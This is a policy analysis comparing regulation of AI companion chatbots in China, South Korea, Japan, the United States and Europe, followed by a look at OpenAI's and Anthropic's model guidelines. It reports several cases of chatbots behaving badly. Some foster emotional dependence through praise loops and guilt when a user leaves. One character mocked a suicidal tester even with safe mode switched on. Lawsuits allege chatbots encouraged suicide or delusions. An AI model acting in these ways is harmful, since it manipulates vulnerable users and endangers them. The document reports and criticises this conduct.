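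A second phase had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps by 2 September, according to 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The regulator singled out several platforms whose AI characters had produced pornographic material or other content harmful to minors. It said those that refused to make corrections would face warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. According to 彭's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026), the regulator had also started a four-month campaign in July to protect minors online, which targets AI characters with harmful personas and checks whether children can get out of minor mode.

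None of the cases in these announcements involves a provider accused of flattering an adult into emotional dependence. Regulators have mainly used their powers against sexual content and poor protection of children, which are easier to prove from screenshots. The shift Chen describes, from regulating content to regulating relationships, has so far happened more in the text of the law than in its enforcement.

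Companies may be stricter than the Measures require. In June 2026 the robot maker UBTech introduced humanlike companion robots for adults, priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan. Virtual partners are legal for adults, but the company told Southern Metropolis Daily that its robots offer companionship and are "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner".

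## Rules in South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan each have a general AI law, but neither has rules in force like China's for AI companions. South Korean politicians and officials are now drafting such rules, mostly to protect minors. Japan's government has named excessive dependence on AI as a risk but has not told companies to do anything specific about it.

### Iruda and the private messages

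Scatter Lab, which now runs Zeta, launched the chatbot Iruda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. Iruda had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month. In early January, users complained that Iruda made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. Scatter Lab suspended Iruda within weeks of its launch.

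The privacy regulator then investigated where Iruda's sentences came from. Scatter Lab had two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which collected users' private conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app. The company trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion of these messages from some 600,000 people, without deleting or encrypting their names, phone numbers and addresses. Iruda replied by selecting a message from a database of 100 million written by women in their twenties, so an affectionate reply could be something a real woman had written to her boyfriend. XiaoIce also reused old messages, but mostly from its own conversations with users.

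On 28 April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission found eight violations and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $93,000). The main violation was using people's messages for a purpose they had not agreed to. The two apps' login terms mentioned "new service development", but the commission decided that this was not explicit consent, because users could not have foreseen that this meant using their messages to build Iruda.

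The other violations also concerned data. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that Scatter Lab collected information from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, processed details of people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of users who had left. The company also posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, which revealed first names, places and whether people were friends or lovers.

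The commission did not penalise Scatter Lab for Iruda's insults or for encouraging people to grow attached to the chatbot. A company with proper consent for its data could have released a chatbot with the same persona and the same emotional effect on users. In January 2021, civic groups had called for "realistic and clear legal norms" for AI so that ethical conduct would not depend on companies' goodwill, according to Asia Economy.

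The industry wrote its own norms first. By September 2023 Iruda was back in service, and Scatter Lab had joined a committee of the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), an industry body. That month KISO published an ethics guideline for chatbots, which it described as the first from a private Korean body (KISO, 2023). KISO's members could decide how to apply the guideline.

### What the AI Basic Act asks of a companion

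South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main requirement for companion apps is that providers of generative AI tell users in advance that the service uses AI and label what the AI produces. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, chatbots may do this with a logo, a pop-up or an on-screen notice, as long as the conversation stays inside the service. Pictures, audio or video that users can download or share need clearer labels.

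The Act sets stricter duties for "high-impact" AI, including risk management plans and human oversight. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, criticises the definition of "high-impact" as unclear. To classify a system, the science ministry considers how widely people use it and how severe and frequent its risks to fundamental rights are, so a companion app with many teenage users might or might not qualify. Further safety duties depend partly on whether training a system took more than 10²⁶ calculations, which has little to do with how attached people become to it.

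Like China's notices, disclosures that a companion is an AI may do little to prevent attachment. The duties that apply to every chatbot don't limit how often a character may praise a teenager or ask her to come back.

The penalties are also small. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than a third of what Scatter Lab had to pay over Iruda. For at least the first year, the ministry will generally not impose fines unless there is serious harm, such as a death. Lee reports that, according to lawmakers, 80–90% of the Act is about promoting the industry, so its leniency is not limited to companion apps.

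### Three ways to keep a child talking

On 29 December 2025, before the AI Basic Act took effect, the National Assembly Research Service, which produces reports for parliament, reported that South Korea's measures against emotional dependence on AI were insufficient. MLex's *South Korea lacks adequate controls for AI chat services, report says* (2025) lists its proposals: make it easy for users to recognise that they are talking to an AI, restrict the advice that AI services give, and amend the Act. The researchers cited California and Illinois as examples. The proposal on advice is related to a dispute among Korean lawyers, described in Asia Economy's *AI-Generated "Prescriptions"*, over whether some chatbot answers amount to practising medicine without a licence.

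The service's second report, published on 20 July 2026, concentrated on children and on the design of chatbots. It identified three tactics that encourage addiction, according to Financial News' *"Good job, I'm on your side"... AI that hooks children on emotions* (2026):

- A "reward loop" repeatedly offers the user praise and empathy.
- "Relationship deepening simulation" makes the user feel that a special bond is forming over time. The bar on Soul that fills as a user and her AI boyfriend grow closer is an example.
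- "Re-engagement prompts" are questions and notifications that keep the conversation from ending.

The newspaper illustrates these with Min-su, a boy in his first year of middle school. His AI character says it has been waiting for him, and when he puts the phone down, it writes, "Is something wrong? I'm worried." A moderator would have no reason to delete either message. Korean law mostly works by removing harmful posts or restricting harmful media after the fact, so it doesn't cover this kind of design.

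Korean law also sets two age limits for protecting minors. The Personal Information Protection Act has special protections for children under 14, while the Youth Protection Act covers everyone under 19. A company needs a guardian's consent to collect a 13-year-old's data through a companion app, but not a 15-year-old's. The 15-year-old is still protected from harmful media, but an affectionate message is unlikely to qualify as harmful. The researchers recommended a single framework for minors, effective age checks, legal standards for addictive features, and "safety by design", which would require companies to assess and reduce risks before release.

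The report describes a chain from emotional dependence to distorted thinking, social isolation and danger. It argues that children are more vulnerable than adults because they have weaker impulse control and are more sensitive to rewards. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show how many children go through the whole chain. 이데일리's *청소년 75% "AI 챗봇 답변 행동에 옮기거나 고려"…중독 설계 막아야* (2026) gives another figure from July, that three in four young chatbot users had acted on an answer or seriously considered it. This figure is also hard to interpret, because it could include a child who followed advice on how to revise for a test.

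### From bills to a planned law

On 22 June 2026 the South Korean lawmaker Jo In-cheol introduced two bills. One would add children and teenagers to the vulnerable groups in the AI Basic Act. The other would make chatbot providers check users' ages, obtain a guardian's consent before a minor uses the service, and limit hours or features if the minor or guardian asks. Providers would also have to give users records of their conversations and set up a system for reporting risks such as suicide and sexual exploitation. In a survey by the child welfare organisation Green Umbrella, 49.5% of children and teenagers said they felt understood by AI (cited in Yang, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes bill to shield children from AI chatbot dangers*).

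These requirements would not directly restrict any of the research service's three tactics. A guardian could limit a child's hours, but the character could still tell the child during those hours how much it had missed her. Parliament was only starting to discuss protecting minors from chatbots in September, according to 이 (2026), in *'AI 친구' 찾는 10대 수십만명…청소년 보호 입법 첫발*.

Lawmakers pressed the media regulator, the Korea Media and Communications Commission, about character chatbots at a parliamentary audit on 12 October. Kim Sun-min's office had tested the chatbots from an account without adult verification, with the "safe mode" for young people switched on. When the tester asked whether they should die, a character mocked them and later produced scenes of death and mourning. 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] AI 캐릭터챗, 보호모드 켜도 '자살 조롱'*, report that 76 of 119 complaints about such chatbots were still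 under review, some after 494 days. The test shows that a protective setting can fail when a user most needs it, though a single test can't show how often this happens.

At the same audit, another lawmaker, Lee Ju-hee, used Zeta as the example and asked for age checks, guardian consent, time limits and a crisis procedure. The regulator's chair, Kim Jong-cheol, agreed in principle and promised to work with other ministries on changing the law, according to 안 and 서's second report, *[2026 국감] 이주희 "청소년 AI 챗봇 제타, 보호장치 시급"…김종철 "법 개정·보완 노력"* (2026).

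The regulator's plans go further than Jo's bills. On 30 November the law professor Kwon Eun-jung, who leads the group studying the legislation, presented an outline of an AI user protection act. The act would divide AI services into four types: generative, conversational, relational and agent. "Relational AI" would include character chatbots, and its providers would face limits on designs that induce emotional dependence or excessive immersion. They would also have to respond to crises such as suicide risk, check the ages of young users and turn on protections for them by default. The act would bar all AI providers from exploiting users' vulnerabilities or making it hard for them to leave.

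According to the iNews24 article *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장* (2026), under the law Parliament would set users' rights and companies' minimum duties, industry codes would supply the technical details, and the government would approve the codes and check compliance. Fines would rise with a company's revenue, whereas the AI Basic Act sets a small fixed maximum. Kwon argued that companies could choose the technical means of meeting their duties but would still have to meet them.

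Go Eun-seop, a lawyer for Wrtn Technologies, which runs the character app Crack, thought it unrealistic to specify each design element by law and wanted to try self-regulation first. KISO is already drafting a guideline for character chatbots with Wrtn's participation, covering disclosure, crises, excessive dependence and age checks. Self-regulation would adapt faster to new products, but some of the companies writing the rules would be ones that earn more when users stay longer. Kim Ha-na, a lawyer who spoke at the same event, was more concerned with what happens after a death. A bereaved family would struggle to prove under current law that a chatbot's maker was at fault, so Kim wanted companies to preserve conversations and bear the burden of proof.

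Shin Hye-jin, a prosecutor at the event, expected talks between ministries alone to take years. So although South Korea has a detailed idea of how to regulate emotional dependence, companion companies there still mainly have to disclose that their products are AI.

### Japan's voluntary rules

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It encourages AI research and use, provides for a national plan and a guideline on appropriate conduct, and imposes no fines. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) notes that the Act lets the government take "other necessary measures" when someone uses AI improperly, but does not clearly define those measures. In principle, officials could use this power against a manipulative AI companion, though companies would struggle to predict when.

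The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development* (2025) followed on 19 December. It applies to domestic companies and to overseas companies that serve Japan, and recommends that each take voluntary steps suited to its own risks. It mentions "excessive dependence" once, in a list of social risks that includes crime and violations of privacy. It doesn't specify whether the dependence is emotional, and none of its recommendations to businesses address it. For misinformation, by contrast, it recommends digital watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated material. It also notes that society's tolerance for AI's risks may change, which leaves room for stricter advice later.

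Japan's government revised its national AI plan in July 2026. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) acknowledges concerns about "the impact of AI on human relationships and excessive dependence on AI". The phrase "excessive dependence" appears five times in the English translation, but three of these are about Japan relying too much on particular countries, companies or AI models, and another is about people who let AI do their thinking. Only the passage on human relationships comes close to the emotional dependence that concerns Korean and Chinese officials.

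The plan calls for research into AI's psychological effects and for "necessary measures as appropriate" to keep young people safe, with the Children and Families Agency in charge. It sets no rule for AI companions. It also promotes AI "based on Japan's culture and customs". That goal could eventually influence how a Japanese companion expresses affection, but the plan doesn't apply it to emotional behaviour.

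Other officials may take up the subject. The Consumer Commission, a government advisory body, has a panel on AI and consumer problems, whose agenda for 4 June included the issues arising from a survey of generative AI users (消費者委員会, *人工知能（AI）技術の利用と消費者問題に関する専門調査会（第4回）議事録*, 2026).

### Loneliness as the problem

A Japanese law in force since 1 April 2024 gives the national government a coordinating body on loneliness and isolation, and has local governments set up councils with private organisations to discuss responses. In a 2023 Cabinet Office survey, 39.3% of people said they felt lonely. Asia Economy's *AI 'Kotomo' That Only Reacts Instead of Providing Solutions* links the law to a wave of start-ups offering AI as part of the response to loneliness. One of them makes the small-talk app Cotomo, which responds within a second with phrases such as "I see" and avoids offering solutions.

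Local governments can work with chatbot companies, although the law does not prescribe chatbots. The AI company PKSHA agreed with Yamagata City to test a service in which lonely residents talk to an AI on the messaging app LINE. If necessary, the service connects them to a counsellor or a municipal social worker. A city trying to reduce loneliness has a reason to welcome such referrals, unlike a company that judges its chatbot by the length of conversations.

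### Acceptance or a habit of voluntary rules?

The legal texts suggest that Japan's restraint more likely comes from its government's preference for voluntary rules on all AI than from public comfort with AI companions. The guideline also carries no fines for spreading misinformation or making sexual deepfakes, and that doesn't imply that Japanese culture approves of them. The 2026 plan also includes concerns about human relationships, so officials do seem to see something to worry about.

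However, a preference for voluntary rules doesn't explain why the guideline includes advice for companies on misinformation but none on dependence. A government equally worried about both could have given voluntary advice on each. The preference also has limits, since a 2026 amendment to Japan's data protection law lets organisations share personal data for AI development without consent under certain conditions, but sets penalties for breaking the associated duties. Officials may accept companions more readily than other uses of AI, or may have thought about them less. Few adults in the Jiji Press survey confided in AI, so the subject may not seem urgent.

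A survey could help separate these explanations by asking the same Japanese adults whether they want binding limits on deepfakes, addictive games and AI companions. If they wanted limits on the first two but not on companions, that would support the explanation of cultural acceptance. If they wanted limits on all three and the government still relied on guidelines, the more likely explanation would be the government's way of regulating. Policymakers' discussions would also help, especially if members of the Consumer Commission's panel explained whether they opposed rules because they saw little harm or because they trusted companies to act.

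The Japanese government's response to a serious case would be harder to interpret. In South Korea, lawmakers began to demand limits after Zeta had drawn hundreds of thousands of young users, only months after a light AI law took effect. Nothing suggests that Korean attitudes to AI companions changed much in those months. If Japan became stricter after a similar case, that would show how quickly a country's rules can change while its culture stays much the same, though culture could still have contributed to its earlier restraint.

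## Rules in the United States and Europe, and how the regimes compare

American states began to regulate AI companions after teenagers died. Europe has no law specifically for AI companions, but Italy's privacy regulator acted against Replika a year before the first of those deaths. The EU's AI Act also covers companions through general rules on manipulation and disclosure.

### The death lawsuits

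Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that he had become deeply attached to an AI character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Singer and Sheehan report that the parties had settled by February 2026. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT had told him. Because Raine had confided in a general-purpose assistant, his case made it harder to argue that only products sold as companions carry this risk.

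By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Some American cases concern adults. In one, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. Another, from March 2026, alleges that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide. State governments have also sued. In a January 2026 complaint, Kentucky accused Character.AI of using addictive design to hook minors.

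American law already gives adults some protection, but usually only after serious harm has occurred, and a settlement leaves no ruling on what the company did wrong. Plaintiffs have to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm. JCOTS has found little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but a family with months of chat records may still be able to prove its own case.

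### State laws

California's Senate Bill 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. A company may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which it must publish. For users it knows to be minors, it must also provide break reminders every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If each missed reminder counts as a violation, a teenager harmed after a company skipped 20 reminders could claim $20,000.

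An earlier draft of the bill would have protected adults too. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, it would have restricted rewards delivered at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and other ways of encouraging more use. It would also have required a notice every three hours for all users. Neither provision survived for adults. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators changed the bill at the industry's request, for example by exempting smart speakers and some video game characters.

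New York's law took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. It applies the three-hour rule to adults as well as children. The law requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and another at least every three hours while the interaction continues, according to Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026). The notice must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, but it doesn't have to suggest a break. Companies must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025).

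Oregon and Washington passed laws in 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027 and regulate how companions behave towards minors. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating romantic interest in a minor or emotional dependence on them. When a minor wants to leave, the companion may not respond with messages of loneliness or abandonment. It also may not use rewards or affirmations to keep a minor talking for longer.

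The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has a similar list of "manipulative engagement techniques", which includes prompting a minor to return for emotional support, praising them excessively to foster attachment, encouraging them to keep secrets from their parents, and producing outputs designed to isolate them from family or friends. The law protects only minors from these techniques, so a companion chatbot may still beg an adult not to log off. It also requires a notice, every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, that the chatbot is not human.

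These protections depend on what a company knows about a user's age. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, explains that SB 243's protections for minors apply only if the company actually knows that a user is a minor, while Oregon's also apply if it has reason to believe so. Washington's law covers known minors and chatbots directed at minors, but doesn't define "directed". A company could avoid SB 243's duties towards minors by not finding out how old its users are.

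### Adam's Law

California closed that gap with Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

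Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day for users under 18. Companies must also turn off notifications and the companion's memory of earlier conversations by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Without memory, a companion loses much of what sustains the relationship. Parents can change these defaults.

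They can't change the rules on emotional behaviour. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be capable of emotion, or claiming a special understanding of the child. The measures must also prevent it from flattering the child out of proportion to the context or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The rule against encouraging reliance could be hard to apply, because a chatbot that responds kindly every time a lonely boy writes to it may encourage him to rely on it without ever suggesting that he should.

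Under the text, when a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the company may either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline, although Lecher writes that it must alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat. The company must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that the child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations.

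The law also requires independent audits and lets public prosecutors and injured children sue, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). But it deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and apparently does not delay the deletion until the replacements begin. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, as is usual for California laws, the three-hour reminders will lapse six months before the new limits start.

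### The federal government

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested their chatbots' safety and limited harm to young people. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

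As of August 2026 Congress had not passed a chatbot law either. JCOTS summarises four bills:

- The KIDS Act, which the House of Representatives had passed, would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours.
- The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions and make companies verify users' ages.
- The SAFE BOTs Act contains disclosures and reminders for minors like those in the KIDS Act, but would also block states from regulating the same matters.
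- The CHATBOT Act would stop companies from advertising a chatbot as if it had a professional licence.

None of them would stop a company from encouraging an adult to depend on a companion. The SAFE BOTs Act could even weaken protection for some children by replacing stricter state rules.

### Europe's general rules

Two bans in the EU's AI Act, in effect since 2 February 2025, could apply to AI companions. The ban on manipulation covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

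Emotional dependence can be part of a violation but isn't one by itself, because a regulator would still have to establish significant harm. Suppose an AI companion tells a man every evening that it will be miserable if he logs off, and he stays up until three. The messages may be manipulative and may have kept him up, but significant harm would be easier to establish if he lost his job than if he was merely tired.

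The other ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Loneliness and grief are not on the list, though a regulator might argue that a very isolated person is in a vulnerable social situation. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. China's companion rules cap fines at 200,000 yuan.

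Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to disclose that a chatbot is AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. California and Oregon likewise require a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an "AI girlfriend" is unlikely to make that mistake, so these rules may require very little of the products most likely to create attachment.

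### Italy and Replika

Italy's data protection authority used privacy law instead. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka, the developer of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Replika asked new users for a name, email address and gender but did not check their age, and it gave sexual replies unsuitable for minors. The regulator also said Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal basis for using children's data, because children can't enter into such a contract.

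In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for its data processing, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no age checks at the time of the order. It also found that the age checks Luka added later were deficient.

The Italian case resembles South Korea's action against Iruda. Both regulators punished a company for how it handled data, because no law yet covered how a chatbot should treat someone who is fond of it. In response to the Italian order, Luka also chose to end erotic role-play for adults in other countries, which the order did not require.

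### Three users in five places

The table compares the regimes using three invented users: a 16-year-old girl who wants a virtual boyfriend, a 30-year-old man who chats with an AI partner for four hours without a break every night, and an 80-year-old woman who wants an AI copy of her dead husband. It covers rules on AI and companions, but not laws on obscenity or on the use of a dead person's image.

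| Place | Virtual boyfriend at 16 | Four hours a night at 30 | Copy of a dead spouse at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Banned, even with a parent's consent | Allowed; time reminder every two hours; no inducing harmful dependence | Allowed; provider must give older users safety guidance |
| South Korea | Allowed, with AI disclosure | Allowed, with AI disclosure | Allowed, with AI disclosure |
| Japan | Allowed; voluntary guidance for companies | Allowed; voluntary guidance for companies | Allowed; voluntary guidance for companies |
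| California | Allowed now, with reminders if the company knows her age; no simulated romance from July 2027 | Allowed; no limit or reminder based on hours | Allowed; no specific rule |
| EU | Allowed, unless the AI exploits her age and causes significant harm | Allowed, unless the AI manipulates him and causes significant harm | Allowed, unless the AI exploits her age and causes significant harm |

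From July 2027, California will join China in barring AI boyfriends for a 16-year-old girl, while South Korea, Japan and the EU have no such ban, so the rules don't divide East from West. California will be stricter than China in some respects. China may allow her an AI best friend and sets no maximum number of hours for companions. California would prohibit that friend from encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support and, by default, would require it to stop after an hour.

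A 30-year-old man with an AI partner gets special treatment only in China, where his provider must remind him of the time after two hours and again after four, and warn him if it finds signs of excessive dependence. In New York, the provider would only have to tell him that his partner isn't human, once at the start and again after three hours. In California, starting in July 2027, an app that doesn't determine users' ages could have to treat him as a child, with a one-hour limit and no romance. To offer adults romance there, a company would therefore need to find out who its users are, much as Chinese companies do.

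All five places allow the 80-year-old to have her copy, but in China she could have trouble finding a provider after the closures on Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao.

### Adult dependence as a harm

The regimes share fewer rules than their similar terms suggest. China, South Korea, the EU and the four American states require some disclosure that a chatbot is AI. China and the four states also require a response when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. China, California, Oregon and Washington have special rules on how companions treat minors.

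The regimes differ most over whether an adult's dependence is a harm that the law should prevent. China's ban on inducing harmful dependence covers adults, including those who never mention suicide and know that the companion is a machine. American states treat dependence as a harm mainly when the user is a child. The EU would need to find manipulation or exploitation as well as significant harm. South Korea has so far only planned limits on designs that induce dependence.

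IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from a privacy association, suggests that American chatbot bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". That describes Washington State's rules for minors well, but its rules for adults require little more than a notice every three hours.

The difference is smaller in practice than on paper, given what Chinese regulators have enforced so far. Just Security also notes that China's safety assessments have no separate category for emotional dependence. It still prefers China's recognition of the problem and recommends that the United States treat dependence as a risk at all ages, without copying China's system.

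### What the regimes borrowed

Some of these rules resemble each other because policymakers read about the same cases and each other's laws. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese policy discussions frequently cite the Character.AI case, although China had not yet had such a highly publicised case of its own. This attention led a Chinese standards body to list addiction to humanlike AI as a risk in September 2025, and the draft companion rules followed three months later. Singer and Sheehan also suspect that the similarities between China's draft and SB 243, such as reminders after long use, are not coincidental, because Chinese experts follow American regulation and often adapt parts of it.

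South Korea's parliamentary researchers cited California and Illinois when they proposed stronger rules. The three tactics they later identified in chatbots for children have close counterparts in American law. Oregon restricts reward loops, Washington restricts romantic bonding and prompts to return, and Adam's Law restricts claims of a special relationship. The researchers may have taken their list from those laws, or they could have reached the same conclusions from the same products.

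JCOTS names seven US states whose proposals follow SB 243. It also recommends a break reminder for all users every two hours, the same interval China uses, though it doesn't present this as a Chinese idea. If a rule can move this easily between countries, its presence in a country's law is weak evidence that it grew out of that country's culture.

### Culture and its rivals

Attitudes to AI companions seem more favourable in China than in the United States, so they can't explain why China's rules are strict. A cultural explanation could start from the value people place on family and other relationships, which would fit China's ban on damaging them. But Washington State's law also protects minors from being isolated from family and friends, so this concern isn't distinctively Chinese.

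The speed of change is also evidence against culture as the main cause. California went from break reminders to a ban on simulated romance with minors in eleven months. Raine's death and his parents' campaign explain this shift better than a change in Californian culture would.

China's political system helps explain the form of its rules. The Cyberspace Administration can issue a national rule without a vote in a legislature, whereas American states have to pass laws and then rely mostly on lawsuits or attorneys general to enforce them. The political system explains less well why China chose to regulate dependence on AI companions, since a regulator with the same power could have left adults alone.

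In the United States, free-speech law may discourage limits for adults. JCOTS describes an unresolved debate over whether a chatbot's output is protected speech and whether users have a right to receive it. In the Setzer case, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage, and the settlement left the question open. Even rules for minors can fail. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Free-speech law can't fully explain the lack of limits for adults, though, because the EU, South Korea and Japan, which don't have the First Amendment, haven't banned inducing dependence in adults either.

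A White House executive order gave states another reason to concentrate on children. It discouraged them from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of it. The American emphasis on children may therefore partly reflect what legislators thought the federal government would tolerate, rather than what they or their voters considered harmful.

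China's experience with gaming rules made its restrictions on AI companions easier to design, but countries with such experience don't always adopt similar restrictions. South Korea banned children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011 until the start of 2022, but has no such limit for AI companions. The comparison isn't exact, because South Korea had dropped its curfew before AI companions became popular, while China had tightened its gaming limits.

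Industrial policy mostly explains why governments are lenient. China promotes AI companions for older people, and Just Security cites an industry estimate that its companion market reached 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in 2025. A government that wants this market to grow has a reason to soften its draft rules, as China did, but no reason to restrict users' dependence on companions in the first place. Japan and South Korea also want to promote AI, and California's legislators made concessions to companies based in their state.

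Less evidence supports the suspicion among Chinese users that the rules are meant to raise the birth rate. Song Wenxin, the designer in Chengdu, told Fu that the authorities ban any app that gets women "too engaged to give birth in real life". Officials have not given this as a motive, and the rules are poorly suited to that aim because they leave virtual partners available to women in their twenties and thirties. South Korea has an even lower birth rate than China but no rules against adults' attachment to AI.

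Experts quoted by Fu offer a more ordinary explanation. Yolanda Ma, who studies AI governance, describes a Chinese tradition of paternalistic rules meant to prevent problems before they occur, and Angela Zhang, a law professor, points to the psychological harms seen in the United States. These two factors together could explain why China acted early and included adults. The paternalistic tradition is arguably cultural, though it concerns what officials may do for people's own good more than how people feel about machines.

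Chinese citizens don't necessarily share their government's view. Some of the users who lost companions in 2026 distinguished between protecting minors and restricting adults, a distinction similar to the one in American state law.

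## What developers train models to do, and how models behave across languages

American states mostly leave adults free to depend on a chatbot, but OpenAI doesn't want its models to encourage that dependence. In October 2025 the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when the user sees the assistant as a kind of companion.

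### What OpenAI lets people change

OpenAI ranks the instructions in the Spec by authority. Users can explicitly override a user-level principle, but nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. OpenAI added "Respect real-world ties" to the Spec at root level. A Japanese user who sees leaning on someone as an ordinary part of closeness, as in amae, could not get ChatGPT to set the rule aside, and neither could a Japanese developer building an app on OpenAI's model.

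Warmth is much easier to change. Users can choose a different tone for ChatGPT and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. OpenAI also made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default in January 2026, and less than three weeks later made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone". OpenAI did not mention a separate default for any country or language when it announced either change, so users in Japan and the United States who never change the settings presumably get the same tone.

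On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed most of the detailed guidance on style, which should now adapt to what people prefer (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that two of the deletions, "kindness" and "love humanity", are more than matters of style. Mowshowitz otherwise found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 guidance on companionship probably still reflects what OpenAI wants.

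Under the new Spec, the model should also follow relevant social norms by default, which could allow for cultural differences. But the model has to work out which norms are relevant. If a Korean woman asks how to tell her parents about her AI partner, her parents, her friends and the other users she talks to online may all have different expectations.

The guidance on human agency limits how far the model may act on its own view of what is good for someone. The model can point out something a user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they would eventually make. For example, if a woman is still chatting at 3 a.m., the model could remind her that she has work in the morning and let her decide whether to keep chatting.

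Since December 2025, OpenAI's Spec has included stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17. The model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with them and encourage those at risk to involve parents or other trusted adults. This age range doesn't match every country's law. South Korea's Youth Protection Act, for example, still covers an 18-year-old, who is too old for OpenAI's teenage principles.

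### Anthropic and the companion companies

Anthropic trains its model Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules for how its models should act.

Under Anthropic's constitution, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. Claude may provide emotional support while also caring whether the person has support elsewhere. A widower who has thought about his nightly conversations and is content with them might pass this test, even though the same conversations could conflict with OpenAI's rule against encouraging emotional reliance. The constitution also says Claude should be wary of flattening the world's diversity, but this general aim doesn't settle how affectionate Claude should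 be in Japanese.

Anthropic also leaves the question of what Claude is more open. According to The Decoder, the company calls advanced models "a genuinely novel kind of entity" and wants Claude to see itself as neither a science-fiction robot nor a digital human. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its guidance on mental health, says the assistant may tell a distressed user that it is sorry but should avoid "pretending to know what the user is going through".

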